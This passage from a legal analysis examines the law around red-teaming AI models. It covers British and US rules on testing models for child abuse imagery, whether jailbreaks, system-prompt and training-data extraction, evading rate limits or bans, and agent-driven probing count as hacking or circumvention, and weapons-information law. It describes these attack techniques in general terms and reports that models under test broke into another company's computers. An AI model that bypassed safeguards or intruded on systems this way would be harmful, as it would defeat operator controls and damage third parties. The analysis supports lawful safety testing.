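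US federal law also requires online services to report apparent CSAM on their systems to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house for such reports, so a company whose test got a model to produce CSAM might have to report its own staff.

The British government acknowledged in a 2025 press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, that the law keeps developers from testing their own models, so abuse images can be removed only after someone has created and shared them. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, argued in a January 2026 *New York Times* article that US law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which frightens companies away from testing. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, on Pixel Envy, quotes the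 passage.

Industry guidance has not solved the problem. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, a guide from an alliance of technology companies, recommends that testing reflect how offenders actually misuse systems "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". An offender's method ends with an illegal image, so a test can't fully reproduce that method and stay legal.

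Companies therefore use proxies, which are lawful tests whose results say something about the illegal case. They fall into a few broad types:

- checking whether the safeguards recognise and block a prohibited request, without letting the model generate anything
- asking for lawful material that the same safeguards should also stop
- searching the training data for known abuse images
- checking whether filters on the model's output catch lawful stand-ins.

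A failed proxy test is good evidence of a problem, because a safeguard that lets through lawful material it should have stopped will probably let through some illegal material too. A passed test is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works. The model may handle illegal material differently from the lawful proxy, and offenders try much harder to get round safeguards than routine testers do. Testing the filter also reveals little about what the model could produce without it, which matters most for models that anyone can download, since users can remove the filter.

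The proxy that outsiders have used most effectively is searching the training data. In December 2023 David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported finding more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images through LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known material, and child-protection organisations that are legally allowed to handle such images confirmed the matches. The organisation behind the list then withdrew it. The search showed that abuse images had been available for training, but not what any particular model had learned from them.

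Some testers want to automate the whole process, with software generating images, classifying them and deleting them before a person sees them. This would spare staff a good deal of distress, but it wouldn't remove the legal risk, because the images would still have existed and someone would have deliberately caused a computer to make them.

A company that doesn't test its model directly may not learn of a failure until its customers do. In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after users generated sexualised images of real people without their consent. According to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page, some countries had banned Grok. It isn't clear that legal fears explain xAI's failure, since testing for sexual images of adults carried much less legal risk and the company could have done more of it.

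### Britain's technology testing defence

The British exemption first appeared in Clause 63 of the Crime and Policing Bill, which created an offence of making or possessing a program for generating abuse images. Four of the clause's subsections let the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) investigate such programs or name somebody else in regulations to do so. That version of the exemption seems better suited to a government laboratory examining a seized program than to a company checking a general-purpose chatbot.

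On 12 November 2025 the government proposed amendments to replace those subsections. Hanson (2025) explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. Text-only models can therefore be tested too.

According to the press release issued that day, reports of AI-generated abuse material to the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds such material and gets it removed, rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same period of 2025. But each report is a webpage, and a note at the end of the release shows that the number of AI images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560, although the number in the most severe category rose. The government's factsheet reports that the IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse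 videos in all of 2025, and its figures imply that the IWF found only 13 the year before.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, when it received Royal Assent, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* page. The testing defence is in sections 111 and 112, which took effect on 29 June. Only some of the Act came into force that day, according to the law firm DWF's briefing on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

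Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not itself protect anyone. It gives the minister a power to make regulations, and the exemption would then work in stages:

1. The minister drafts regulations that create a defence to the listed offences, and both Houses of Parliament approve them.
2. The minister authorises a person or organisation, usually with conditions.
3. The authorised tester examines whether somebody made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether it could be used that way.
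4. If the tester breaks a condition, the minister can enforce it under the regulations or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The defence covers acts done "in the course of, or in connection with" a test, so it can include storing the results and sending them to an engineer as well as generating them. Section 112 lists the offences the defence applies to, including most of the obvious ones but not several related offences that Parliament created in the same Act.

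| Subject | Main offences on the list | Related offences not on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Child sexual abuse** | Making, possessing or sharing indecent images; possessing guidance on abuse; making or supplying an image-generator | Pornography in which a participant pretends to be under 16 |
| **Extreme and violent pornography** | Possessing extreme pornography; possessing or publishing images of strangulation | Pornography showing sex between relatives |
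| **Intimate images of adults** | Sharing real images; creating fake ones or asking for them | Making or supplying a tool for generating fake ones |

The gap for intimate images matters most at present, because the ban on tools that generate them has been in force since 29 June. The ban covers anything that a reasonable person would think was made, adapted or supplied for that use. An image model might fit that description if a tester has removed its safeguards to see whether it will then undress people in photographs. The tester would have to prove that they were acting to prevent crime, or that they took all reasonable steps to stop the tool being used on people who had not consented. The minister can add offences to the list by regulation, and may simply not have reached this one yet.

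The power to change the list exists partly because criminal law differs across the United Kingdom. According to Hansard, a minister told the House of Lords on 27 November 2025 that the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's justice department both wanted the defence to apply in Scotland and Northern Ireland. UK ministers have to consult each of them before making regulations on matters within its powers.

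### Who could be authorised, and on what terms

The Act does not limit who can be an authorised tester. The press release mentions AI developers and child-protection charities such as the IWF, and the UK government's memorandum on the new powers adds staff of the Home Office and other departments. A university could qualify too if the minister agreed. The Act contains no right to apply, no criteria for choosing between applicants and no right of appeal against a refusal, although the regulations might add these.

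Most of the conditions are also undecided. The government promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to help design safeguards for sensitive data, prevent illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers' wellbeing. The minister may set conditions in the regulations or for each tester individually, and may charge fees to recover the cost of running the scheme. Such fees might matter to a small charity, though hardly to a large developer.

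The regulations can also make breach of a condition a separate offence, punishable only by a fine. According to the government's memorandum, this may be needed for testers who have an authorisation but fail substantially to follow the safety rules. The lesser penalty suggests that such testers would not automatically face prosecution for the images themselves, but the Act doesn't settle this, and it is probably the most important question to resolve in the regulations. If testers could lose the whole defence over a clerical error, such as a late report or a badly labelled disk, they would risk up to 10 years in prison for otherwise lawful work, and cautious companies would avoid testing.

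Parliament has to approve the regulations but will have no say over individual authorisations. In its memorandum, the government calls these "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" and argues that ministers need to change them quickly so that testing doesn't stop when a tester leaves the scheme. The need for speed is a fair reason for leaving out a parliamentary vote, but it doesn't explain why sections 111 and 112 don't require the government to publish the names of authorised testers or any account of what they find. Without this information, the public would have to trust that the scheme was working.

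There is no sign that ministers had made the regulations or authorised anyone by early December 2026. A British developer that ran a direct test today would therefore still have to rely on the defences that predate the Act.

### The ban on image-generators

The new offence of making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images is in section 72 for England and Wales, with matching sections for Scotland and Northern Ireland. Under the older law, abuse images were illegal but a model trained to produce them was not. Offenders were adapting ordinary models using collections of abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and selling the adapted models. Section 72 had not come into force by late August 2026.

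The ban applies to any "thing", including a program, a file or an online service, made or adapted for creating abuse images. The government's factsheet says this "will not criminalise AI developers", and a general-purpose model does not seem to fit the definition, because its developer made it for other uses. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who consented to it or knowingly allowed it are also guilty.

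Testers who modify models have more reason to worry. To answer some safety questions, such as how much work an offender would need to do to alter a model and whether a built-in protection would survive, they have to make the same alterations themselves. Anyone who altered a model this way to test whether it could produce abuse images would probably have adapted a thing for creating them, whatever their motive.

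Testers who build an image-generator would have the crime-prevention defence. They would have to prove their purpose, but not that the act was necessary, which the 2003 defence for making images requires. A tester without an authorisation might therefore have a better defence for building an image-generator than for producing a single picture with it, which looks like an accident of drafting. The testing defence would remove this difference for authorised testers because it covers both offences.

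### Should testing be compulsory, and who is left out?

The scheme is voluntary. The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, a British charity, welcomed it in November 2025 but said that testing "cannot be optional" and that AI developers should have a duty to use the scheme. The companies most likely to volunteer already take the problem seriously, and a company that has not tested for faults can say it doesn't know of any.

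However, a general duty to test would require more people to create and look at abuse material, in more places, and each of those places could leak it. A small company that offers a slightly modified version of somebody else's model may not be able to store such material securely. A more sensible rule would require testing only for models that can produce realistic images or video and that reach many people, and would let developers send a model to an authorised body instead of testing it themselves. Either way, the authorisation scheme would have to be running first, because the government can't reasonably require companies to do something that is still a crime.

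Independent testers also object that they are exempt only if the minister names them. The government has so far spoken mainly of developers and charities. An unnamed university researcher who suspects that a popular model produces abuse images could not lawfully check, and would have to report the suspicion to an authorised tester and hope that it acted. Developers have an interest in how their own results look. The IWF has no such interest, but it is only one organisation and there are many models to test.

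The case for a short list of authorised testers is stronger here than for hacking. Few people need to handle this material, and outsiders can do useful work without it, as Thiel did with the training data. Under a licence, the authorities check researchers' credentials beforehand, so courts do not have to judge their sincerity afterwards, a question that troubled the judges in *Atkins*. But if every authorised tester were a developer or a body that depends on developers for money, nobody would be in a good position to contradict a company's claim that its model was safe.

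### Proposals in the United States

The best-known American proposal, made by Pfefferkorn in Stanford research, is a safe harbour that would let technology companies test their models rigorously without fear of prosecution, as described in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn argues that because tens of millions of people use the major companies' models, the government should encourage those companies to make them as safe as possible. In an earlier paper on the law of computer-generated abuse images, Pfefferkorn noted that people could already make realistic explicit images on ordinary home computers before the law had adapted to the technology.

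A safe harbour of this kind would not affect the models that many offenders have downloaded and adapted for their own use. It would mainly help by making public services safer and by letting developers check a downloadable model before they release it, while they can still change it.

In the January 2026 article, Pfefferkorn called for immediate hearings in Congress and compared the situation with hacking law. The Justice Department protected good-faith security researchers in 2022, only after serious attacks by Russian hackers, and Pfefferkorn warned against waiting years again, according to a Newser summary.

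Congress does not appear to have created such a safe harbour since then. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, deals with a related problem by encouraging developers to screen their training data for known abuse images. Developers need protection both for screening data and for trying to make a finished model produce new images.

The Justice Department could act without Congress by promising not to prosecute responsible testers, as it did for security research. The promise would be less reassuring here because penalties are heavier and many child sexual abuse offences have no statute of limitations. Few company lawyers would let staff make abuse images under a policy that the next attorney general could withdraw. An Act of Congress would give more secure protection, but it would have to define who counts as a tester, and legislators may be reluctant to vote for anything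 that opponents could describe as legalising abuse images.

Even a federal Act protecting testers might not be enough, because more than 40 states have their own laws against AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images. Unless Congress expressly overrode those laws, a state prosecutor could still charge a tester whom federal law protected. A company with offices in California and servers in Virginia would have to consider both states' laws.

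## Does jailbreaking or probing an AI model break hacking or anti-circumvention law?

In the United States, writing a prompt that gets a model past its refusals probably breaks neither hacking nor anti-circumvention law. The Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that such prompts do not circumvent an access control, and after *Van Buren* it is hard to argue that sending text to a service you are allowed to use is unauthorized access. The risk is higher for a tester who comes back after a ban or gets a model to fetch other people's data. No US court appears to have decided whether a jailbreak breaks either law. Almost every testing technique can also breach a company's terms of service.

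### Jonathan Weiss's petition

The Copyright Office took up the question because Jonathan Weiss petitioned it in 2023 for a new exemption. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, Weiss wanted researchers to be allowed to bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias, and to share the techniques that exposed it. Weiss asked for measures against misuse but proposed no wording, and did not speak at the April 2024 hearing.

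Larger groups asked for a broader exemption. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, argued that it should also cover other harmful output, such as sexual imagery, faked content and copyright infringement. HackerOne and a firm called OpenPolicy agreed. A group of academics, including Kevin Klyman, supported them and proposed calling the work "trustworthiness" research, because that term was broader and more familiar than "alignment" research.

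The supporters said that companies' account requirements, rate limits and guardrails got in researchers' way. Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, and guardrails are the training and filters meant to stop harmful output. The supporters also said that researchers feared being sued and having companies close their accounts, and that they had less legal protection than people who test for security flaws.

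Rights holders and software companies opposed the petition. The two bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs pointed out that manufacturers were building AI into players and televisions, so an exemption for AI systems might let people break the locks on films. A lawyer for a coalition of creative industries told the hearing that the proposal covered "any computer under the sun". More damagingly, the opponents argued that nobody had identified a lock that was stopping the research. They said the obstacle was the terms of service, a contract that the Copyright Office has no power to override.

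John Lynch, who headed the Justice Department's computer-crime section, wrote a letter in April 2024 stressing the value of research into the safety and trustworthiness of AI, and Senator Mark Warner did the same in May. Lynch's section advises federal prosecutors on hacking charges, so his letter gives researchers some reassurance, although a letter in a copyright proceeding is not binding.

### Why the Office refused

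Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, first narrowed the proposal to generative AI systems that companies run on their own servers, because all the evidence of difficulty concerned those systems. She left out devices with built-in AI, since nobody had described a problem with them, and models that people download, which researchers were choosing because no company could close their accounts.

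Perlmutter agreed with the supporters that copyright probably protects some of the programs around a model, such as the user interface and the filters. She also agreed that all four fair-use factors would favour the researchers if their work did involve a use that needed justifying. But people who ask for an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention prevents their lawful work, and she found that it did not.

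Companies could obstruct the research even without the ban. They can close accounts, limit purchases, or change a model mid-study without telling anyone, and an exemption would not require them to give researchers access. The supporters' own evidence helped to prove this. The academics had written that the risk of losing an account alone could deter researchers, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which they cited, acknowledged that legal protection does not prevent suspensions.

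The examples in the record also involved account bans more than legal action. One study of jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. It did not cite fear of a lawsuit as a reason. Midjourney banned Reid Southen while he was testing whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts and finished the work, but Midjourney banned those accounts as well and kept the subscription fees. It also added a general threat of "legal action" to its terms, but there was no evidence that it had threatened Southen with a claim under section 1201. Other researchers had tested ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard without reporting any trouble.

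Perlmutter accepted that supporters do not always need to produce a threatening letter to prove a chilling effect. But she gave weight to the lack of any concrete example here because she doubted that a company could win such a case. This is a reasonable way to apply the statute, but the test is hard to pass when deterred researchers have no project to describe.

She also saw a risk that granting an exemption would imply that similar testing outside its terms was illegal, when it probably was not. If the rule had covered only "good-faith trustworthiness research", for example, a company could have argued that a hobbyist's jailbreak must be circumvention, since otherwise researchers would not have needed an exemption.

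The Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on the recommendation, and they took effect on 28 October 2024.

### An official opinion instead of an exemption

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA, 2024), which the Register must consult, supported an exemption modelled on the one for security research. It agreed with Perlmutter that several of the supposed locks did not legally count as locks. It disagreed with her about prompts that reveal a model's hidden instructions, and it gave more weight than she did to academics' statements that they feared the law.

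The agency also answered the argument that contracts were the real obstacle. It said that a researcher may face a smaller penalty for breaking a user agreement than for violating section 1201, so removing the larger risk would still help. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If it counted every prompt as a separate act, a run of 10,000 automated prompts could cost the researcher at least $2 million, whereas a company suing for breach of contract would normally have to prove its losses.

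NTIA asked the Office, if it refused the exemption, to say explicitly which techniques fell outside the ban. It observed that neither side in these proceedings has much incentive to examine that question. Researchers who want an exemption have to suggest that their own work may be illegal, and rights holders do not want an official finding that a control they use is not covered by the ban.

Perlmutter did much of what the agency asked, so the refusal came with a reasoned official opinion that researchers don't need an exemption. That opinion is useful to a lawyer advising a university, but it is less secure than an exemption, because a judge is free to disagree with it and because Perlmutter based her conclusions on the evidence before her about the AI systems of 2024. Unlike an exemption, though, it doesn't expire after three years.

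### The law applied to each technique

The table shows the likely legal position of an independent tester in the United States. Most of these answers are predictions, because courts have hardly begun to consider AI models.

| Technique | Circumvention? | Unauthorised access? | Remaining contract claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompting past refusals** | Probably not | Probably not, if the model only writes text | Breach of usage rules |
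| **Opening a new account after a ban** | Probably not, if the login is valid | Quite possibly | Breach of the terms accepted with the new account |
| **Automated querying** | Probably not | Probably not, from an account in good standing | Breach of limits on volume or automation |
| **Extracting hidden instructions** | Disputed | Unsettled | Breach of rules on reverse engineering or confidentiality |
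| **Extracting training data** | Probably not | Probably not | Breach of rules on extracting data |
| **Altering downloaded weights** | Probably not, unless the file is encrypted | No, on the tester's own machine | Breach of the model's licence |

### Prompting past refusals

Companies build guardrails in three main ways, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. They run separate filters that check a prompt before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. They add hidden instructions to each prompt. They also train the model further to make it less likely to produce objectionable text.

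The law protects a control only if people normally have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to get to the work. Passwords and decryption keys meet this test. Perlmutter found that guardrails do not, because users don't have to supply anything to gain access, and an almost unlimited range of prompts will produce an answer. She noted that in one study OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was trying to evade them.

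The figure on phishing is weaker support than it seems, because the law can protect a measure that works poorly. In 2000 a federal judge in New York rejected the argument that the encryption on DVDs was too weak for the law to protect. A better reason is that a guardrail limits what the model will write but doesn't affect who can use the software. A user still has the same access to the program after the model refuses a request. The disc-protection bodies made this argument when they opposed the petition, although it helps jailbreak researchers more than it helps rights holders.

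Perlmutter also doubted that jailbreaks bypass anything, because the system processes them like any other prompt and the user has only found words that work. She thought that even the technique most like traditional circumvention, adding apparently random text to a request, might not impair a model's training any more than clever wording does.

The CFAA leads to a similar answer. Under *Van Buren*, someone with valid access breaks the Act by entering a part of the computer that is closed to them. A phishing email that a model refuses to write does not exist until the model writes it, so it is not stored in a part of the computer closed to the user. A company could still cite the footnote in *Van Buren* that left open whether limits found only in contracts count, but that would be a weak basis for a hacking case.

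The answer changes when the model is connected to other systems. Suppose a tester persuades a shop's customer-service assistant to open another customer's order history. The tester has obtained a record they were not entitled to see, and it hardly matters that they used English rather than code. A tester can avoid this problem by opening two accounts, if the terms allow it, and using one to try to access the other's orders.

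### Coming back after a ban

Perlmutter described systems that check a user's login as a "paradigmatic example" of an access control, so breaking into one could violate section 1201. But most district courts have held that logging in with a valid password is not circumvention, even without permission to use it. In a 2004 case, a judge held that a company had not bypassed the login system of a competitor's online service when it entered with a password issued to somebody else. A banned researcher who opens a new account, or borrows a colleague's, is therefore probably safe from an anti-circumvention claim. Perlmutter added that finding such conduct outside this ban did not mean she approved of it.

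Hacking law is stricter. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), *Facebook v. Power Ventures* means that a platform can revoke an outsider's access by telling the outsider to stop. A banned tester is in a similar position, because the AI company has told them to stay out.

The tester could reply that anybody may register, so access isn't restricted. That argument worked for hiQ because LinkedIn's profiles were on public pages, but most AI services require a login. The form of the ban probably matters too, because a court would want to know whether the tester understood that their permission had ended, and that is much less clear from an automatic notice about unusual activity than from a lawyer's letter. Southen's second and third accounts may have been outside copyright law's anti-circumvention ban, but no court has decided whether they were lawful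 under the CFAA.

### Automated querying

Perlmutter did not regard a rate limit as an access control, because it doesn't require users to supply anything, only to avoid sending too many requests. Software that slows down when the service returns an error is closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to write such software.

Perlmutter thought spreading requests across several internet addresses was probably not circumvention either, though it is less innocent and she had little evidence to go on. She relied on a 2016 ruling about a coupon website that had blocked traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. Visitors could still reach the site through other providers, so the block did not effectively control access to it.

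*Van Buren* also helps testers who exceed a rate limit, because the limit governs how they use a service they are already allowed to enter. But sending so many requests that the service crashes can fall under the separate provisions on damage. Heavy testing also costs the company money, because every answer uses computing power. Perlmutter said she would have had to weigh those costs, and their effect on companies' ability to offer free services, if she had needed to consider an exemption for testing on other people's servers without permission.

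### When an AI agent does the testing

Many testers now give repetitive work to AI agents, which raises the question of who is using the target computer. The Ninth Circuit answered that question for a shopping assistant in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), decided on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first ruling by a federal appeals court on AI agents and the CFAA.

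Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. The browser runs on the user's computer, but the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store. It also objected that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, a step that would have let Amazon block it. In March 2026 a trial judge issued a preliminary order against Perplexity.

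The Ninth Circuit lifted the order. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation, and that the assistant was a tool the user had used to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, and exchanging screenshots and instructions with the user's browser did not count as accessing Amazon's computers. Smith added that courts must read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's interpretation could have exposed ordinary shoppers to charges of aiding a crime.

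The EFF, whose brief the court quoted at length, said the conclusion was right both legally and technically. The trial judge's decision had drawn strong criticism. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalls calling it "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the Act to this technology.

For AI testers, the ruling helps identify who is responsible for the access, but it does not settle whether the access is lawful. A tester who sets an agent to probe a chatbot is probably the one accessing it, and cannot pass responsibility to the agent or its developer. Someone who publishes an automated testing tool is in a better position, at least if others run it on their own machines. A firm that sends the requests from its own servers contacts the target directly, so it could not use Perplexity's main argument.

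The ruling also affects people who test agents. A researcher who tests on a real shop's site whether a shopping agent will make fraudulent purchases is accessing the shop's computers. The court did not decide whether Amazon's customers had authority to use the assistant in this way, and Smith noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Using a copy of the shop on the researcher's own server would avoid the problem, though the copy might not reproduce everything an agent would encounter on the real site.

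The decision is preliminary, and the judges confined it to the facts before them. They left open whether a company might control an agent so closely that the company itself gained entry. For testers, the most useful part may be the court's reluctance to adopt a "novel interpretation" of a law meant to stop intrusion, because a company that called an ordinary jailbreak computer hacking would be asking for such an interpretation.

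### Hidden instructions and training data

Researchers try to extract the system prompt, the unseen text that a company adds to a conversation, because it can show what the company has told the model to conceal or favour. This is the technique the two agencies disagreed about. NTIA thought using a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt would be circumvention if the company had trained the model not to reveal it, but Perlmutter thought it probably would not be.

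NTIA has a stronger case when a jailbreak extracts a hidden system prompt than it has for other jailbreaks. A long system prompt may well be a copyrighted work, and it exists before the user asks for it, so the refusal blocks access to a particular text. But the law requires a control that people can pass with the owner's authority, and a model trained to refuse everyone offers no authorized way to pass. A court could go either way on this question, and also on hacking law, where a company might compare the hidden text to a closed folder and a researcher would answer that the company chose to put it into the researcher's own conversation.

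Companies have started to make such claims. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in federal court in Massachusetts, alleging that Pathway had used prompts to steal the service's hidden instructions. OpenEvidence's claims included computer fraud, circumvention and theft of trade secrets. The court does not appear to have ruled on whether such prompts break either Act. A researcher who published such instructions to inform the public would be a more sympathetic defendant than a competitor, but could face the same claims.

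Models memorise some of their training data, and testers can sometimes get them to repeat it, which raises a different problem. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities recovered thousands of passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. Perlmutter did not consider this technique. If the passages are copyrighted, the owners are usually authors and publishers, and the AI company may have no authority from them to restrict access to their work. If a newspaper tests whether a model will repeat the newspaper's articles, it is the copyright owner, so it can hardly be circumventing a control without the owner's permission.

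After The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI said in a February 2024 court filing that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. It was referring to prompts that had produced passages from Times articles. The filing asked the court to dismiss parts of the newspaper's case but did not make a hacking claim against it. Perlmutter called the accusation vague and could find no clear link to section 1201.

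Memorised text is also a poor fit for the CFAA, because the model reconstructs it from its weights rather than opening a stored file. Privacy law could still apply if the text contained personal details, and publishing them could harm the people they describe.

### Altering downloaded models

The CFAA is not a problem for people who download a model's weights, as long as they work on their own machine or on a rented one whose owner allows it. The anti-circumvention law probably does not apply either. Perlmutter considered whether fine-tuning, or training a model further on new data, would count as circumvention if it weakened the model's refusals. She thought a claim would face several difficulties, including that fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken refusals by accident, which makes it hard to describe them as an effective lock. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's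 weights at all.

Two cases are less simple. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers, so the account and contract problems apply again. Other models come installed on phones or similar devices, and the manufacturer may have encrypted the weights. A researcher who decrypts them gets past an access control in the ordinary sense, and would need the exemption for security research or a fair-use argument.

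Licences are the main risk with openly available weights. Some forbid listed uses, and a tester who trains a model to produce harmful material may breach them. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY v. Blizzard* that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term limits the permission to use the work and concerns a right that copyright protects. A ban on hateful output probably fails the second requirement, so the developer would have only a contract claim, and the tester may have caused it no measurable loss.

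### British and German law

British law may be harsher on people who extract hidden instructions. Under the Computer Misuse Act, permission must cover the specific kind of access. In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a credit-card company employee who was allowed to view some customers' accounts had no authority to view others. A prosecutor could likewise argue that permission to chat with a model does not include permission to read its hidden instructions. The argument is weaker for ordinary jailbreaks, because the tester only gets the model to write something new.

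In the Modern Solution case, a readable password counted as a special protection, so a tester in Germany could not safely assume that a model's refusal was too weak to count as one. But the German hacking offence concerns stored or transmitted data, so it too fits hidden instructions better than text that the model generates.

### Why security research is better protected

A tester who sends a bank's chatbot hundreds of questions under invented identities is doing security research if the aim is to find a way to make it reveal other customers' balances. Using the same approach to test whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people with African American names probably isn't security research, even though many of the requests may look the same in the bank's records. Perlmutter noticed this overlap in the studies she read. One covered 13 kinds of forbidden output, from malware to legal advice,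 and used nearly the same methods for all of them.

The law treats security research differently from research into bias in AI models because the copyright exemption and the Justice Department's charging policy cover only research into security flaws. Security researchers also spent years collecting evidence before they obtained a general exemption, and people who study bias in AI models have had much less time to do so.

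A better reason for the distinction is that security flaws can be tested fairly objectively, by checking whether someone can do what the system's owner meant to prevent. People disagree much more about which answers are biased or harmful. The disc-protection bodies complained that the purposes the petitioners described were "effectively without any limit at all", and almost anyone who gets a model to produce offensive material could say they were testing its trustworthiness. But this is a reason to define the research carefully, not to give someone who finds that a model discriminates against loan applicants less protection than someone who finds that it leaks their addresses.

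NTIA suggested that if the Office would not create a new exemption, it could interpret the existing security exemption to cover at least some research on trustworthiness. NTIA viewed a tendency to discriminate as a flaw in a system's security or safety. Perlmutter declined, saying that nobody had petitioned to expand the security exemption and that the evidence might not have justified it. The change would also have achieved little, because the petitioners wanted to test companies' servers without permission, which that exemption does not allow.

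This limit makes security researchers' advantage under copyright law smaller than it seems. If they jailbreak a hosted model without the operator's consent, they too must argue that a jailbreak is not circumvention.

The gap matters more in criminal law, where someone studying bias can rely only on the part of the Justice Department's policy about terms of service. That part is enough for someone who only invents a customer profile, but it helps much less if someone returns after a ban or reaches a closed part of the system.

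### The classes proposed in 2026

Perlmutter invited the supporters to return with better evidence in the next rulemaking. There was no AI research exemption to renew, so they would have had to file a new petition by 24 August 2026. The notice of 28 October lists ten classes, but the U.S. Copyright Office's overview of the proceeding names only Class 8, on repair. The overview does not mention AI research, so it does not show whether any of the other nine classes would cover AI testing.

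A new exemption would not normally begin until October 2027, and its supporters would have to show that section 1201 had prevented research that a company could not have stopped without it. NTIA warned in 2024 that a process granting exemptions only every three years has difficulty keeping up with fast-moving technology. Renewing the security exemption unchanged would still not cover research on bias. A petition about encrypted models on phones and other devices would probably have a better chance than Weiss's did, because encryption is plainly an access control and the researcher can own the device.

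## What law applies to tests of whether a model can help build weapons or attack networks?

Bypassing a model's refusals probably isn't a crime in the United States, but the law may restrict the text the model produces. US laws on biological and chemical weapons and on bomb-making instructions depend on purpose or intent, so they don't apply to most evaluators. Nuclear secrecy and export rules restrict some information regardless of why someone has it. The legality of testing hacking ability depends mainly on whose computers the model attacks. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and no exemption for defenders clearly covers that.

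### Weapons laws that depend on purpose

The main federal statute on biological weapons, 18 U.S.C. 175, contains two offences. According to the official text on GovInfo, the first is possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon", or knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to do so, and the maximum sentence is life in prison. The second, which the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* describes as broader, is knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a "prophylactic, protective, bona fide research, or other peaceful purpose". It carries a sentence of up to 10 years.

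This wording makes purpose part of the offence, so a prosecutor probably has to show that the accused had no peaceful purpose. It also lets a court consider quantity, because a tiny sample fits a research project better than a large stock does.

An evaluator who only elicits and stores text hardly needs this protection, because both offences concern physical things, and written instructions aren't an agent, a toxin or a delivery system. A tester who reports a dangerous answer to the model's developer isn't knowingly helping anyone make a weapon either. The purpose test starts to matter if the evaluator tests the model's advice in a laboratory. For the most dangerous pathogens, a good purpose isn't enough, because the laboratory must also register with the government.

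The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 takes a similar approach. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for "purposes not prohibited" and their types and quantities fit those purposes, which include industry, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. The drafters needed such a test because factories use some of the same chemicals that weapons do. The convention also forbids helping anyone "in any way" to do what it bans, and Congress put a similar rule into American criminal law in 1998. An evaluator might give such help by publishing a model's working answer, but not by keeping it private, and prosecutors would have to prove that the evaluator acted knowingly.

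A third law, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), does apply to text. It forbids teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person doing so intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient plans to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years. In 2003 Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website that carried instructions for explosives, pleaded guilty under this law and received a year in prison.

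Storing such information is not an offence under section 842(p), and sending it to a developer's safety team lacks the intent the offence requires. British law is stricter, because a person who collects information useful to terrorists needs a reasonable excuse. Even in the United States, a hobbyist who keeps a chatbot's answers about explosives but has no written test plan would find them harder to explain than would a company with a protocol and a named supervisor.

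### Nuclear information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "restricted data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the material they need, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't mention where the data came from. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document.

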